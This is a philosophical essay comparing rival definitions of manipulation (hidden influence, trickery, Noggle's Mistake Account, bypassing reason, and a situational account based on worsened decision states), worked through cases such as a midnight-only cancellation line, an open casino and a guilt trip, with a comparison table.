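In *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) focus less on whether a person's reasons are good than on whether the person knows what is going on. They argue that people who are persuaded or coerced can still explain why they acted. A clerk who hands over money at gunpoint, for example, understands the situation. Manipulators interfere with a decision without the target realising it, so targets who find out later feel "played", in the article's word.

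The article tells two stories about someone who loves martinis. In one, he ought not to drink, and his friends parade the finest martinis in front of him until he has one. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because he knew what his friends were doing and could take it into account. In the other, he plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. Different friends, who know that he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. According to the article, they have manipulated him, even though he made a better decision by his own standards.

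Noggle's 1996 account gives the opposite answer in both cases. Tempting people is manipulative because it gives them a desire that goes against their judgment, while the posts are not manipulative because they draw attention to something true and relevant. The situational account gives the same answers as Noggle's. The second case is harder for Susser and colleagues. The drinker may well resent the plotting, but the secrecy seems to matter more for the friendship than for his decision, since a friend who sent him the same articles openly would have given him the same reasons to stay sober.

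It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can roughly guess why the warnings are there and what they are supposed to do. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink. On this view, an influence is hidden if it violates assumptions that people can usually rely on.

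The bribery example looks a lot like deception. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk argues that hidden influence always involves deception in a broad sense, because the target is either wrong about the manipulator's aims or methods or unaware of them. This claim is plausible for the bribed officials, since the public would be wrong about why the warnings exist. It is less plausible for the cue on Ana's cancellation page, because she has no belief about the cue, and keeping someone ignorant does not always amount to deceiving them.

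The hidden-influence account is most convincing in cases of targeting. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said that it did not intend the research for targeting advertisements. If an advertiser did use such information, a girl would see the advertisement without knowing that it had appeared because she was feeling low. On the situational account, it would matter whether the advertiser had timed the offer for a moment when she would judge it badly, and telling her about the timing would not necessarily make it harmless.

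### Why regulators and engineers like this approach

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, calls hidden influence perhaps the most influential idea about manipulation and notes that it appears in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's "full awareness or understanding". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, similarly describes manipulation as often covert, though it also mentions exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

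Defining manipulation as deception, trickery or hidden influence is appealing partly because inspectors can often check for falsehood and concealment. They can compare a hotel's bookings with the claim that only two rooms are left, and they can see whether a website labels a paid recommendation as paid.

Concealment is harder to check than falsehood, though. As Klenk points out, the hidden part could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how someone produced the message. In the last case, any influential text written by AI would be manipulative unless it was labeled. "Full awareness" is also a demanding standard, since few people in a cafeteria could say why they picked the fruit.

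A firm can also stop hiding an influence without weakening it. Suppose Ana's firm announces on its website that its cancellation line opens at 11 p.m. because tired callers are less likely to go through with it. Customers would be furious, and some would presumably leave sooner. But the firm would no longer be deceiving anyone or hiding anything, and Ana would be just as tired when she called. Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, which show some things and leave others in the dark. A designer who checks only for hidden influences could approve this phone line.

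### The objection from open pressure

Much everyday manipulation is open. When a teenager nags his parents for a new phone, they know what he wants. A boy whose friends press him to smoke also knows what they want. If these are cases of manipulation, then manipulation isn't always hidden, and it doesn't seem to require the target to believe anything false.

Barnhill's example of a guilt trip is a problem for several versions of the view. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike hides nothing, so this is not hidden influence. He also thinks that Janice should feel extremely guilty, so her emotion is appropriate by his own ideals, and Noggle's 1996 definition doesn't cover him. Hanna could say that Mike manipulates Janice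 if her guilt really is excessive, but then we have to settle how dangerous New York is and how much an adult owes to anxious parents.

The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a case without the complication of such sincerity. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, while making no secret of wanting her to relapse. Wilson relapses during a stressful period, and her work suffers so much that she loses the promotion.

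Susser and colleagues deny that Adams manipulates Wilson. They argue that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she was moved by bad reasons. Neither description fits very well. This would be an odd kind of coercion, since Adams makes no threat and leaves her free to refuse. And Wilson need not accept any bad reason. She might pick up the glass while thinking that she has every reason to put it down. Susser and colleagues consider weakness of will and say that a drinker who consciously struggles and loses has still made the decision. That may be true, but to conclude from it that Adams didn't manipulate her, we must already accept that manipulation has to stop people from making their own decisions.

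One argument still supports the hidden-influence view despite such cases. If a target sees the influence and willingly goes along with it, it can be hard to say what is wrong. If the target doesn't go along willingly, the influence begins to look like coercion. Klenk thinks this dilemma is the main theoretical argument for requiring manipulation to be hidden, although he rejects the requirement and defines manipulation as careless influence.

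Another reply is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's loyal friend, but not the nagging teenager, who really does just want a phone. Gregory Whitfield's weaker version requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. This fits the first time Ana's firm asks whether she is sure, because the firm could say it is protecting people who clicked by accident. By the seventh time nobody would believe that, yet the nagging is, if anything, more manipulative.

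Noggle argued in 1996 that some pressure is a form of trickery. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, and Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. Noggle says that Hansel is trying to make his preference seem more important than it is. He may be, but Gretel could know how little his preference should count tonight and still give in, because dinner with a sulking person is miserable.

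### Noggle's Mistake Account

In his 2025 book, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes, a view he calls the Mistake Account. He no longer tries to explain pressure as a form of trickery. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure works when and because it leads to *akrasia*, acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The nagged parent still thinks a new phone is a bad idea but buys it anyway.

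It grew out of an idea in his earlier article, which treated temptation as a way of making people want what they believe they shouldn't have. The new account extends this from desires to choices, and it explains Gorin's case much better. Wilson knows that she shouldn't drink, and Adams openly wears her down until she does. According to Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account can also be put in terms of how well people track reasons. That brings it close to the views of Massimo Renzo, Hanna and Gorin, who define manipulation through its effects on reasoning.

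It is not obvious that pressure works through akrasia. The encyclopedia leaves the question open and cites Cohen's 2025 book as a source of doubt. A case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's work on informed consent in medicine illustrates this doubt. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but he is intimidated and agrees, partly to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation. Yet the patient may not be acting against his judgment, because he may have sensibly decided that taking the drug is worth it to keep the doctor's goodwill.

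The nagged parent could likewise conclude that buying a phone is better than another month of nagging. If so, the Mistake Account implies that the teenager hasn't manipulated anyone. Oddly, mild nagging would then be manipulative if it made a parent give in against their better judgment, but nagging so unbearable that giving in became the sensible choice would not be. Noggle could reply that the second teenager is doing something more like coercion, or that most people who give in to nagging do regret it and aren't really striking a bargain. The second reply is a psychological claim that examples alone won't settle. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced that Noggle and Cohen would respond to each other's books in an issue scheduled for September 2026, with comments from four other authors to follow in March 2027.

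The Mistake Account is the closest of these views to the situational one. Tired, frightened or rattled people are presumably more likely to act against their own judgment, so putting someone in that state is an obvious way to induce a mistake. If Ana still believes at midnight that she should cancel, but hangs up anyway, she has acted akratically. If she is so tired that keeping the subscription starts to look reasonable, the mistake is in her judgment itself. In both cases, Noggle can say that the firm manipulated her. He can also count the invented exit fee as manipulation, which the situational account leaves out.

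The two accounts differ over whether anyone has to make a mistake. In the invented example with 1,000 subscribers, the new hours moved 300 people from a calm state to an exhausted one and raised their chance of failing to cancel from 5% to 50%. About 150 of the 300 failed to cancel, and 15 of those would have failed anyway. On the Mistake Account, the firm manipulated the other 135, because it caused their mistakes. On the situational account, the firm did the same thing to all 300, because it made each of them more likely to choose badly. It failed with those who managed to cancel, but we can object to what it did without finding out whose mistakes it caused. Noggle could call the unsuccessful cases attempts, as his 1996 definition would, but only if the firm was trying to make people choose badly, and it may not have cared whether they did.

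A case from *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* shows how much the Mistake Account can depend on what someone is thinking. Alan says publicly that everyone ought to volunteer for medical research, but he never has, because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, secretly arranges for them both to appear on a live television show and asks him on air to join a trial. Alan says yes. If he thought as he spoke that he ought to refuse, he acted akratically. He may instead have overestimated how much the audience would care, as people tend to, in which case he had a false belief. Or he may have judged correctly that refusing would humiliate him, in which case it is hard to find a mistake.

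To apply the situational account, we would ask whether Alan would still have agreed if he had been given a day to think, with the same audience waiting for his answer. The audience has to stay the same because public embarrassment is a real drawback of refusing, and the account is only about how well he weighs it. We can't rerun Alan's evening, but we could put the question to a hundred people on the spot and to another hundred with a day's notice, and compare how many agree. That would show how much the surprise changed people's answers, but not whether it made them worse.

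## Manipulation as bypassing or impairing reason

Carl gets a yes out of Alan partly because nobody can think very hard in the few seconds before answering a question on live television. So perhaps the manipulation lies in what happened to Alan's reasoning, whether or not he ended up with a false belief. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) thinks that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulators always bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, but he argues that this view is false. These capacities are people's ordinary abilities to revise their beliefs logically, weigh options by their own values, take in new information and act on what they conclude.

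### Going around reason

An influence literally bypasses reason when it changes what people do without their deliberating at all. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message telling you to drink Coke flashes past too quickly to notice and you then buy one. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well. Gorin mentions a more thorough method, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic, Beth, into working harder.

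This sort of influence is alarming even when it is for someone's own good. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes critics of Thaler and Sunstein who compare a driver forced by law to wear a seat belt with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver resents the law but still chooses to obey it, while the man brushes his teeth without having chosen to.

The philosopher Eric Cave adds influence that works through unconscious motives, which he calls "motive manipulation". In an example Gorin bases on Cave's work, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend, and halfway to the theatre he triggers her buried compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cave's category also includes near-hypnosis and crude conditioning, like the kind Skinner's students are said to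 have used on him.

The literal view is right about these cases but misses nearly all other manipulation. None of Irving's ten tactics stops Tonya from thinking. If he nags her, she can still ask herself whether holding out is worth the trouble. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives, so this is a problem only for people who want to turn his idea into a full definition.

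Some manipulators even depend on their targets' ability to reason. In another of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God's existence, but he regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches. His listeners infer that he is like them, which gives them what looks like a reason to vote for him. The tactic would fail with anyone who couldn't draw that inference.

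### Letting something else into the decision

Raz takes a looser view, on which manipulation can pervert how people form preferences and adopt goals, as well as how they reach decisions. Someone can deliberate throughout and still be manipulated, if something enters the deliberation that shouldn't be there. Sunstein's best-known definition is similar: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. It also takes judgment to decide how much reflection is sufficient, since choosing a mortgage calls for more than choosing a biscuit.

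Both views can cover guilt trips and Jack's remark about the lay-offs. But if any non-rational influence is enough, they also cover a lot that seems innocent. Sunstein's test cases include the frightening pictures on cigarette packs. Someone who has smoked for thirty years already knows that cigarettes cause cancer, so she learns nothing new from the picture, which works mainly by scaring her. But as the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby has pointed out, it isn't obviously manipulative. Nor is asking a child "how would you feel if someone did that to you?", though the question appeals to feelings at least as much as to facts. The job applicant in a good suit raises the same problem.

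According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling all of this manipulation and some of it harmless would leave us with the same problem, because we would still have to say what separates the harmless kind from the rest.

A more promising response is to count some emotions as part of reasoning. The picture may get the smoker to take seriously a danger she has only known as a statistic. But fear can also mislead people. Along with the cigarette packs, Sunstein also lists a campaign advertisement that shows ugly photographs of an opponent, with terrifying music and accurate quotations taken out of context. Both the packs and the advertisement use pictures to frighten people. If fear is a good guide in the case of the packs but perhaps not in the case of the advertisement, the idea of bypassing reason doesn't explain why.

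Counterexamples are less of a problem for Sunstein than for most, because he means his definitions to cover important cases of manipulation rather than all of them.

### Making deliberation worse

Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The cigarette packs don't worsen deliberation if they lead smokers to give a real danger its proper weight. The advertisement does if it makes voters more afraid of the opponent than his record justifies. The suit worsens deliberation little, if at all, since interviewers see suits all day and don't conclude much from them.

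Gorin had already tried out several versions of this idea. In one of his cases, officials who want to consolidate their power frighten the public before proposing a security law, and citizens then give too much weight to safety. Fear interferes with their reasoning, much as anxiety interferes with Jill's.

In another case, Dr Rasmussin manipulates a patient without putting her in any such state. Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't going to kill her, and he thinks it would be wasted on her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% do not, and she decides that it is too risky. He has used a flaw in her reasoning that most people share, without frightening or exhausting her. Hanna can still say that Jackson deliberated worse than she would have with the other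 wording. The situational account has more trouble with this case, unless we stretch "circumstances" to include the wording of a sentence.

Suppose a doctor uses the same trick on a severely depressed patient, to help her make the choice that fits her considered judgment but that she finds hard to make while ill. Gorin thinks this is manipulation, though not wrong. If he is right, manipulation doesn't have to make anyone's decision worse. Hanna could answer that the doctor's trick isn't manipulation, or isn't the type he is describing, and I doubt ordinary usage is firm enough to settle the matter.

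The case of a con man is harder to explain away. He plans to tell you a big lie in two months and wants you to trust him by then, so he gives you sensible advice, argues soundly and says things you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You reasoned well throughout and learned something. But if you found his diary a year later, you could reasonably say he had been manipulating you. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments.

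This may be why Gorin's own 2018 definition concerns the influence rather than any damage to the victim's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling manipulation a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The con man gave good advice because it worked, and he would have given bad advice if that had worked better. Jones, likewise, would presumably have quoted a different book to a different crowd. Gorin's definition is close to Klenk's view that manipulation is careless influence, and it may cover too much. A barrister also chooses arguments because they will move the jury, yet few people would call a sound closing speech manipulative, perhaps because everyone in court knows that a barrister's job is to persuade.

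### Turning people's reasoning against them

Renzo's version (2025) gives the victim's reasoning a larger role. On his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, "in order to induce them to fall short". People can fall short by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, illustrates both with an office considering an anti-discrimination policy. You might play on a colleague's insecurity so that he opposes the policy, or persuade him to support it for the sole reason that the boss will be impressed.

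Renzo's earlier article explains the interference as a gap between actual and apparent reasons. For example, Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. She reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill him. But Clint is innocent, and she has every reason to leave him alone. Because Al has misled her about what she ought to do, trying harder to do it leads her further wrong.

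Al's plan works only if Bianca thinks. That is why Renzo denies that intoxicating people or hitting them on the head manipulates them, since this could stop them from deliberating at all. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to paint the fence, because Tom pretends to enjoy painting it.

Bianca's mind is also working normally. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that victims of manipulation still make their own choices, and Renzo grants that Bianca can do so as well as if an optical illusion had fooled her. So on his account, a manipulator can leave people's powers of reasoning intact and still cut them off from the reasons that matter. In his 2025 work, Renzo treats this as a special way of using people, since the manipulator uses their own reasoning to achieve his aims. He thinks even someone who manipulates you for your own good uses you in this way, because they don't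 leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue your goals.

All these views need an account of which reasons count. By Ms Jackson's own values no treatment is futile, so she had good reason to insist on hers. But if Rasmussin was right that it would use up scarce resources, there may have been a better reason to refuse it, whatever she thought. He led her astray if only her own values count, but he may have led her to the right choice if other reasons count too. Renzo can call it manipulation either way, since she refused because of the wording, which is a bad reason to refuse anything.

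The choice of standard does sometimes change the verdict. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses people who argue for something they believe and can justify, but leave out true information because they fear it would mislead the listener. For example, a nurse who recommends a safe vaccine might not mention an alarming statistic she knows is irrelevant. She has helped her patients if the aim is for them to respond to the facts as they are, but if the aim is for them to weigh the evidence themselves, she has withheld some of it.

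### When the capacity itself varies

A person's ability to respond to reasons varies over time, though philosophers often write as though it were fixed. Dowding and Oprea complain that many accounts of manipulation leave out how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. One rough measure of the ability is how much has to be at stake before someone acts on a reason. Ana can still respond to reasons when she is tired, but more has to be at stake. At midnight, €10 a month is no longer enough to make her cancel, though a bill for €1,000 probably would be.

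If the capacity varies like this, a firm can impair Ana's reason without putting anything into her mind, just by moving her decision to an hour when her reason is weak, as the midnight button does. The button is a model case for the situational account, but it also seems to meet Hanna's test, since the late hour is a non-rational means and makes her deliberation worse. The situational account might therefore be just the impairment view applied to tired people.

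That is partly true, but Renzo's version leaves room for disagreement about how the influence works. Al influences Bianca's deliberation directly by giving her evidence to reason from, while the firm gives Ana nothing to reason from. Renzo separates three things a manipulator can act on: people's circumstances, their values, and their view of what they have reason to do. He doubts that one analysis fits all three. His example of acting on circumstances is human shields. Soldiers who put civilians in front of them give the enemy a real reason not to shoot, and an enemy who holds fire is reasoning well. The midnight button also changes Ana's circumstances, but it gives her no good reason to keep paying. It doesn't alter her values or mislead her about the facts either, so it doesn't fit easily into any of Renzo's groups.

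Renzo could say that what the firm does is more like getting Ana drunk, and therefore isn't manipulation. But he excludes intoxication because it deprives people of deliberation altogether, which only heavy drinking does. Someone who pours a homeowner three glasses of wine before discussing the price of her house wants her to deliberate, but badly. It would be odd not to call him manipulative. If pouring the wine counts as manipulation, it is hard to see why choosing a late hour for the same purpose doesn't.

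The views can also disagree about whether to judge the process of deciding or the resulting choice. Suppose a customer has spent an hour deciding between two coats, and an assistant who wants a sale starts turning off the lights. He stops comparing them, takes the one he liked at first sight, and wears it happily for ten years. If people like him generally choose at least as well in a hurry, the assistant hasn't manipulated him on the situational account. But she has cut his reflection short, so on Sunstein's definition she may have. Hanna's verdict depends on what makes deliberation "worse". If deliberation is worse only when it tends to produce worse choices, Hanna agrees with the situational account here.

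Defaults raise the same issue. In another of Sunstein's test cases, a city requires utilities to supply clean energy unless customers opt out to save money. Someone who never opens the opt-out letter hasn't reflected at all, so the default might count as manipulation under Sunstein's definition. It doesn't under the situational account, because it leaves people as rested and attentive as before.

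The two accounts also disagree about Gorin's con man, but in the opposite direction from the coat case. He manipulates you with his good advice on Gorin's view, but not on the situational account, because you choose at least as well as you did before you met him. It is less clear what Gorin should say about a lawyer who gives her client honest, sound advice to settle but deliberately waits until two in the morning, when the client will be too tired to argue. To apply his test, we have to decide whether the influence is her advice or its timing.

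## How the accounts judge the same cases

The lawyer who waits until two in the morning is also a hard case for the situational account. Her client is too tired to think properly, but settling is the right choice, so he may decide no worse than he would at noon.

Philosophers usually test definitions of manipulation on cases like this by comparing what a definition implies with what people would ordinarily say. Jongepier and Klenk warn that these ordinary judgments may mostly be those of philosophers in rich Western countries. A clash with one of them therefore counts against a definition, but the definition may still be worth accepting.

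The table applies five accounts to nine cases. The trickery column leaves out akrasia, which Noggle's later account adds. Including it would change some of the column's answers from no to yes. The situational column uses the four conditions given earlier: baseline, move, drop, and gain or disregard.

| Case | Deception | Trickery | Hidden influence | Bypassed or impaired reason | Situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
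| A firm lies to a rested Ana about an exit fee | Yes: she believes in the fee | Yes: same false belief | Yes: she can't tell that the firm made it up | Disputed: she reasons well from a falsehood | No: she is as clear-headed as before |
| A cancel button works only after midnight | No: the firm says nothing false | Doubtful: she is only tired | No: she knows the hours | Yes: she deliberates badly | Yes: she decides at a worse hour |
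| The firm nags Ana openly | No: it says nothing false | Only if it causes undue guilt | No: she sees it happening | Yes, if it wears her down | Yes, if it wears her down |
| A malingerer forces a psychiatrist's hand | No: she sees through him | No: her mental states are sound | No: she knows his plan | No: she reasons well | No: only her options change |
| Cigarette packs carry frightening pictures | No: the danger is real | No: the fear fits the danger | No: the purpose is plain | Disputed: they work by fear | No, if smokers choose better |
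| A casino openly offers free drinks and no clocks | No: its sign is honest | Perhaps: it feeds desires the gambler disowns | No: the sign explains it | Yes: drink dulls judgment | Yes, unless consent excuses it |
| A seller waits for a customer's weak hour | No: she tells the truth | No: she adds no fault of her own | Yes, if he can't tell why she called then | Disputed: she didn't cause the impairment | Depends on when she would otherwise have called |
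| A doctor's honest news upsets a patient | No: the news is true | No: distress fits the news | No: he is open | No: he gives her a reason | No, but only because of the fourth condition |
| A friend's lie keeps someone away from an abuser | Yes: she believes the lie | Yes: same false belief | Yes: she doesn't know what he is doing | Disputed: false premise, better choice | No: she chooses better |

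On all five accounts, the malingerer does not manipulate the psychiatrist, although many people would say that he does. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, discusses an everyday case of the same kind. A couple are arguing about whether to go camping when one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go. The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation, and it does sound like it. On the situational account, however, the other parent's trick is underhanded but not manipulative, because the reluctant parent knows exactly what has happened and makes a sensible decision.

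### A casino that hides nothing

Suppose a casino has no clocks and gives its customers free drinks. A sign at the entrance explains that people who drink bet more and that people who can't see the time stay longer. Maria reads the sign and decides that she can afford to lose €200. By three in the morning she has lost €900.

All four conditions hold. Without the drinks, Maria would have been sober when she decided whether to go on betting. The casino changed that, she chose worse by the limit she had set herself, and the casino kept the money. On the situational account, then, the casino manipulated her despite the sign. On the hidden-influence account it didn't, because the sign told her what the drinks were for. Neither answer seems quite right. It surely matters that Maria knew their purpose, but knowing it when she arrived didn't keep her sober.

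One repair is to exempt people who, in their ordinary state, accept both the new state and its likely effect on the choice in question. Some customers go to a casino partly to drink and lose track of time, and the account shouldn't treat them as victims. But Maria agreed only to an evening that would cost her €200 at most, so the exemption wouldn't cover her. If the casino had asked for her limit on arrival and refused her bets once she reached it, she could hardly have complained about the drinks. The exemption makes the account harder to apply, because somebody has to judge whether the consent was real. Ana, for example, presumably clicked "I agree" on terms that mentioned the cancellation hours, which may not amount to real consent.

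The casino also has bright machines and large jackpots, which raise the problem of ordinary temptation. *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower* separates strategies that deplete a person's willpower from those that only strengthen or weaken desires. Plausibly, free drinks deplete willpower and an exciting game only strengthens the desire to play. The distinction helps because an exciting game is a reason to stay, while a third gin doesn't make the roulette more worth playing. An account that condemned everything tempting would also condemn ordinary businesses such as bakeries. For a gambling addict, though, the sight of the machines may be as disabling as the gin is for Maria, so we can't classify a casino's methods without knowing who its customers are.

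### Whether the casino does anything wrong

Perhaps the casino manipulates Maria but doesn't wrong her. Gibert's view allows this answer. In her summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning. She thinks it is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference.

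*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap by comparison, and a basketball player who taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he starts taking foolish risks. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong. On her view, the casino would wrong Maria if it slipped vodka into her lemonade, since Maria has a right not to be drugged. If Maria accepts the free gin, it is harder to name a right that the casino infringes.

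Parmer objects that people disagree about tactics like the saleswoman's, so Gibert's intuitions about them don't prove much. Even if the tactics are permissible, that may be because a convention excuses them, as when basketball players accept taunts as part of a competition that is good for all of them. Manipulation could still be wrong wherever no such convention applies. The casino can't easily use this excuse, because only its customers drink, whereas basketball players can all taunt each other.

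Gibert also has to find an infringed right in every case of wrongful manipulation. In one case she discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert offers no general theory of which rights we have, and a right not to be misled is very close to the right against manipulation that she denies. The complaint seems fair. But if Gibert is right, defenders of the situational account don't have to explain why worsening someone's state is wrong in itself. Their account would only describe what some manipulators do, and they would need a further argument to show that it is objectionable.

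### A seller who waits

Petra sells solar panels. She knows Jonas finishes a run of night shifts every Friday morning, so she calls him then, and he signs a contract he would have refused on Sunday. Everything she tells him is true, and she had nothing to do with his shifts.

If Petra would otherwise have called on Sunday, her call is manipulation under the situational account, because she has moved Jonas's decision to a worse time. But suppose her colleague Henrik makes the same call, and only because Jonas is exhausted. Without Henrik's call, Jonas wouldn't have made any decision about solar panels, so there is no baseline state to compare. Henrik's call therefore fails the first condition and doesn't count as manipulation. This verdict must be wrong, because Jonas has the same complaint against both of them, and Henrik is if anything the more predatory.

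The account can avoid this result if it also covers people who get someone to decide at a particular moment because that person will choose badly then. Jonas's tired state would be compared with the state in which he ordinarily decides about large purchases. The account would then treat exploiting a bad state much like creating one. The two still differ, since a seller who deliberately kept Jonas awake would wrong him even if he never signed anything. But as far as the contract is concerned, it is hard to see why it should matter who made him tired.

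Some rival accounts don't depend on who caused the vulnerability. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), for example, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. A website that did what Petra does would meet this definition if Jonas didn't know why the offer came on a Friday.

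The wider account must not count everyone who deals with people at bad moments as a manipulator. Most of an undertaker's customers are grieving, but he doesn't choose when they come to him. He manipulates them only if he makes use of their grief, for example by pressing them to choose a coffin on the spot because he expects they won't compare prices.

Even then, the situational account doesn't count one of Cohen's cases of manipulation as manipulation. A beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. He then approaches the father, who has his hand in his pocket and his children watching. The father gives him money, acting on his own values. The situational account excludes this case because the father doesn't choose any worse than usual. The beggar has waited for a moment when a generous man will notice a good reason to give. Charities that send appeals just before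 Christmas do something similar, and calling all of them manipulative seems harsh.

### A doctor with bad news

A doctor tells a patient, honestly and kindly, that her cancer has come back. She is so upset that she refuses a treatment she would have accepted after a night's sleep. Nobody would call the doctor manipulative. Yet his news moved her from calm to distress, and with the same information she would have chosen better if she had stayed calm.

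Only the fourth condition protects him, and its present wording doesn't protect him very well. Suppose that the patient's refusal gives him a free Saturday, though he would much rather have spent it operating on her. He has gained from the drop, so the account says that he manipulated her. That is absurd, and the trouble comes from the word "gains". A better condition would be:

*Purpose or disregard.* The steerer wants the chooser to make a particular decision, and either relies on the worse state to produce that decision or doesn't care whether it does.

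The honest doctor no longer meets the condition. Nor do the wedding couple with the open bar, who don't want their guests to decide anything in particular. A doctor who blurts out the diagnosis in a corridor, with no view about what the patient should do next, is callous but not manipulative. But a surgeon is manipulating his patient if he wants to operate and hands over the consent form straight after the bad news because he has noticed that patients don't argue then. This is so even if he uses the same words as the honest doctor.

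In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk also looks at what manipulators fail to care about. He thinks they are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. The honest doctor passes this test because he speaks to help the patient understand her situation. The surgeon's words also pass, but his timing fails, though only if we count it as part of his influence.

The situational account appealed to researchers partly because they could test it by comparing how people choose in two states. An experiment could show that patients decide worse in the first hour after a diagnosis. To learn whether a particular doctor was counting on that, researchers would need more than the experiment. They would have to look at his emails, his habits, or what he did when somebody pointed out the problem.

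### A friend who lies for a good reason

In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stories about Irving and Tonya, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The story doesn't specify his tactic, so suppose he tells her, falsely, that the partner already has someone else living with him. She stays away, and a year later she is glad she did.

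Under the situational account, Irving did not manipulate Tonya, because she chose better. But most people would think that he did, even if they would have done the same. The encyclopedia adds that it would have been morally preferable for him to find another way to help, which suggests that there was a moral reason against what he did. One proposal is that he undermined her autonomy briefly while strengthening it overall. A test based only on results can't account for that brief loss of autonomy.

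The problem also arises without a lie. Suppose Irving keeps Tonya up talking until she is too exhausted to drive to her partner's flat. He is using the same method as the firm with the midnight phone line. He has manipulated her if we judge how well she was deliberating, but not if we judge her choice by its result, which exhaustion improved. The third condition's phrase "tends to decide worse" could mean either.

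Cohen argues that neither the process nor the outcome alone can settle such cases. In one of his examples, Michael has excellent advice for Rachel, which is to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. So he gives her the advice in a flat voice and hides his excitement. Rachel then has good reasons in front of her and is less likely to reject them for a silly one, but Cohen still thinks Michael is acting manipulatively. Cohen also imagines someone using an impeccable process badly, by presenting a valid formal proof to a listener who won't be able to follow it and will be too proud to admit this.

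Sarah Buss holds that manipulation and deception are "often quite benign and even valuable", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all of it. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting someone flatter them, hide their own worst habits, and choose the lighting and wine carefully. The lighting and wine change the state in which the other person decides, and few people would want to do away with them.

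Defenders of autonomy can reply that whatever an autonomous person would accept isn't the wrongful kind of manipulation. Cohen goes further than Buss and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts the small ways people soothe each other's insecurities as manipulation. If either is right, the situational account can describe only the harmful part of manipulation. But on their view, calling someone manipulative would no longer be much of a complaint.

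### Narrow the account, add deception, or give up on a definition

The definition's clearest gap is still that it doesn't cover lies told to clear-headed people. Cohen narrows this gap slightly with the example of Smith, who wakes up in a foul mood. When a passerby asks him whether the street leads to the market, Smith says he doesn't know, because the truth might lead to a conversation. Cohen thinks Smith lies without manipulating, since he pays no attention to the passerby's mind and has no plan that involves the man. So a theory of manipulation needn't cover every lie. But it should cover the lie Ana's firm tells when it invents the exit fee to keep her paying.

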